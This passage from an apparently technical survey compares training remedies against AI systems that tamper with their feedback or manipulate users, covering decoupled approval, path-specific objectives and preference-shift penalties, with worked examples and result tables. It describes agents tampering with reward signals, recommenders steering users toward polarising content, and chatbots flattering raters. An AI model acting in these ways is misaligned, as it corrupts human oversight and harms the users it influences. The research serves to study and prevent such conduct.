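The simplest version for a recommender is a frozen preference model. *Agent Incentives* proposes modelling a user's original opinions and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, regardless of what the user actually clicks on. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes don't affect the reward.

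Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, show how the influence can return through the training data. Suppose that in past sessions, early polarising posts led to more clicks later. A model fitted to those sessions will predict more clicks after polarising posts, and freezing the model preserves that prediction. The recommender then earns reward for polarising posts, even though the current user's clicks no longer count towards its reward. If past users had reacted by leaving, the model would have made different predictions and the recommender would have learned different behaviour.

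That dependence matters to Kenton and colleagues because they define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. By that definition, the recommender influences its users in a goal-directed way, even though the diagram contains no such path. They conclude that a diagram is a reliable guide to incentives only if the rules that govern its other variables don't depend on one another. Developers could probably avoid much of the problem by fitting the model to judgments of single items that people made before any feed had affected them.

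A fixed evaluator also keeps any weaknesses it started with. It may overrate confident answers, for example, or miss some kinds of harm, as Williams and colleagues' veto model did.

### Rating one action and carrying out another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, keep the human supervisor but separate the action the supervisor rates from the action the system takes. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely based on the supervisor's approval, with a horizon of 1.

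Suppose the supervisor would give an honest action 6 and a tampering action 3, but carrying out the tampering action adds 5 to the next score the system records. If the system gets feedback on the action it carries out, the tampering action scores 8 and the honest action scores 6. With decoupling, if the system carries out the tampering action with probability p, the honest action scores an average of 6 + 5p when the system asks about it, and the tampering action averages 3 + 5p. Tampering raises both averages by 5p, so the honest action leads by 3 on average for any p.

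The general proof takes one line. If δ is the true approval and c the distortion, the expected update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k)]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the distortion drops out. This works only if c is the same whichever action the supervisor rates.

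Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks. The approval came from another agent that the researchers had trained on the true rewards.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
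| Approval with a horizon of 1 | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, with no blocks to exploit | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the switch to approval and a horizon of 1. Agents trained that way no longer went looking for the blocks, but still threw any they came across on the way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. In a second version of the algorithm, decoupling only reduced the rate from 26 to 12 per cent.

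Decoupling doesn't help when the rated text itself sways the rater. Suppose a flattering answer deserves a 3, but reading it makes a person add 5 points. The chatbot can send the user a different answer, but the rater still has to read the flattering one to rate it, so it gets an 8 and beats an honest answer that gets a 6. The bonus now depends on which answer is rated, so it doesn't cancel out. Uesato and colleagues call such outputs "self-aggrandizing actions" and acknowledge that these violate the assumption behind the proof. They suspect the method can still work if a system rarely tries such actions, but a chatbot can easily produce flattery by chance.

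The method does cancel the influence that one answer has on the ratings of others. If reading a charming answer makes a user more generous, the scores of all drafts rise equally. Asking raters to choose between two answers has a similar effect, since a good mood that improves their opinion of both equally doesn't change which one they prefer.

Developers could protect raters from the text itself by showing them only a neutral description of the answer, such as "recommends a visa without giving reasons". The ratings would then depend on who writes the description, and much of what makes an answer good is hard to describe without quoting it.

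A lasting change in taste also affects some ratings more than others. For example, a user who comes to like crime clips rates those clips higher. Decoupled approval gives the system no incentive to cause that change. But once the answers a user has read have changed their taste, training favors answers that suit the new taste.

### Removing the reward for a change

Path-specific objectives target one causal path and leave the rest of the objective as it was. In their 2022 paper, Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, as political beliefs may be. Training then scores each action as if the delicate part, Z, had developed as it would have done under some default action $\bar a$:

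$$\mathcal{U}^{\,\bar a}_{\pi,a} = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\; Z_{\bar a},\; a}$$

Here, a is the action being considered, π is the policy for later steps, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the default course of Z. The action's score does not depend on its actual effect on Z.

The riverside example illustrates this. The agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
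|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward of 1, episode ends | Reward of 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, episode ends |
| Barge | The person lands in the river, reward of 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate evaluates every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Barging and then taking the short way would earn nothing under that assumption, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

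If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that acts at random 10 per cent of the time. It sometimes barges by accident and then benefits, which raises its average reward to 1.43. Similarly, a recommender would never push readers towards crime clips to earn later clicks, but it would serve a new taste for those clips if one developed, even if the feed had accidentally caused it. This is one reason the objective slowed the drift in the simulated news recommender without stopping it.

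Several other remedies are special cases with different defaults. Current-reward-function optimisation and frozen preference models hold the delicate part at its present value, while decoupled approval uses a second action from the same policy. Context swapping is a looser version that only weakens the incentive. All of them require an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Beyond a single step, developers can't get this estimate from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions.

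In principle, developers could also treat the rater's impression as delicate and score the brisk visa answer as if it had made the same impression as the plain one. But a reader takes in the tone and the advice together, so the two are hard to separate. As a rough substitute, developers could ask another person to rate the same advice written in plain words.

### Penalising the change itself

Removing an incentive does nothing about side effects, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, make the change itself costly. Their objective scores each item that a user chooses three times:

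$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})\big]$$

The three scores use the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a feed that picks items at random. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two scores count. With both weights set to 1, a crime clip might score 1 by a reader's new taste, 0 by the old one and 0.4 by the random-feed taste, for a total of 1.4. A long report shown to the same reader before their taste changed might score 1, 1 and 0.9, for a total of 2.9.

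To estimate these preferences, the researchers trained a model on records of what simulated users saw and chose. They could then predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change its users. The table gives average totals per simulated session for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
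|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 1, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Horizon of 1, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender did best when judged by users' new tastes and worst when judged by their original ones. The recommender with a horizon of 1 also moved users away from what they had wanted, though less far. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon recommender made users' choices suit their original tastes much better. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by 30 per cent, which would matter to a company that depends on clicks.

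The result was almost as good when the researchers trained the recommender on the learned model of the users. The model overestimated how well the unpenalised long-horizon recommender would do by users' initial preferences (1.28, when the true figure was −0.08), but it still ranked the penalised one higher. The experiment favoured the method in other ways. The researchers designed the simulated users so that a recommender with a long horizon would benefit from steering them, and they gave the model the rule linking preferences to choices. With real users, both the benefit of steering and the rule would be uncertain.

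The penalty method also treats engagement as a sign of what the user likes, even when a misleading headline attracted the click, so it still rewards momentary influence. A random feed isn't neutral either, since months of random articles would also change people's tastes.

### Which changes should an objective allow?

A penalty for leaving a user's initial preferences behind treats those preferences as the standard, and in some cases they are a poor one. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues examine the extreme version, in which the person's initial cognitive state scores every step:

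$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose developers fit a reward model to a user called Charlie, then train the chatbot to maximize that model's reward over many turns. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot earns reward for encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them later. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when training begins, the policy that earns the most reward is to keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

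Tying the objective to initial preferences still leaves some incentive to influence people. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life he had chosen. Pushing him into that life would still count as a success under his initial preferences.

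Other objectives allow some preference change but restrict it. A natural-shift objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system. A constrained objective maximises reward but forbids the system from moving preferences away from those the person would have had without it. A unanimity objective allows an influence only if the person would approve of it both before and after the change.

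All three remedies would keep Bob away from the conspiracy theories, but they would also stop the AI trainer from nudging the tired woman on the sofa, whose payoffs are the same as Bob's. The natural-shift objective rejects the nudge because she would stay tired without it, and her tired self scores it at −100. The constrained objective forbids it because it would energise her, and unanimity gives her tired self a veto. Teachers and therapists would often face the same veto, since many people who later value a change would have refused it at the time.

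Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was so restrictive that doing nothing was the only acceptable behaviour in many situations. The natural course of someone's preferences isn't always good, because friends may be drawing them into conspiracy theories without an AI's help. To treat Bob and the woman differently, developers need information that the payoffs don't contain, such as whether the person asked for help changing.

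### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Path it cuts | What researchers tried it on | Momentary influence | Lasting preference change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | Output → later events → later rewards | Two language-model tasks and a grid | Still rewarded, including impressing the overseer | No longer rewarded unless the overseer favours it; side effects remain |
| Hindsight ratings (RLHS) | Output → belief about the outcome → rating | Simulated customers and 200 people | No longer rewarded for false beliefs that the outcome exposes; flattery may still pay | Still rewarded, and more so after a real delay |
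| Current-reward-function optimisation | Output → later reward function → later rewards | A worked example on a grid | Still rewarded where the current function has a flaw | Not rewarded if the stored function gives the score; one version resists correction |
| Counterfactual reward function | Output → actual reward function → later rewards | A worked example on a grid | Still rewarded where the counterfactual function has a flaw | Not rewarded; the system also ignores changes people welcome |
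| Frozen preference model | Output → later preference → reward | Causal diagrams | Still rewarded where the model has learned a weakness | Not rewarded, unless the model learned from people whom earlier outputs had influenced |
| Decoupled approval | Action → distorted feedback on that action | A 3D game | Still rewarded when the rated text sways the rater | Not rewarded, but training follows any change that occurs |
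| Path-specific objective | Output → delicate state → reward | The barging example and a simulated recommender | Still rewarded unless the impression counts as delicate | Not rewarded; side effects remain |
| Penalty on preference shifts | None; it adds a cost | A simulated recommender | Still rewarded | Smaller, side effects included; useful change costs reward too |
| Initial-preference objective | Output → later preference → score | Small worked examples | Still rewarded where the initial preferences have a weakness | Not rewarded for better scores from a changed person; can lock people in |
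| Natural-shift, constrained and unanimity objectives | Output → unapproved or unnatural change → reward | Small worked examples | Still rewarded where the scores reflect it | Mostly blocked, along with much useful help |
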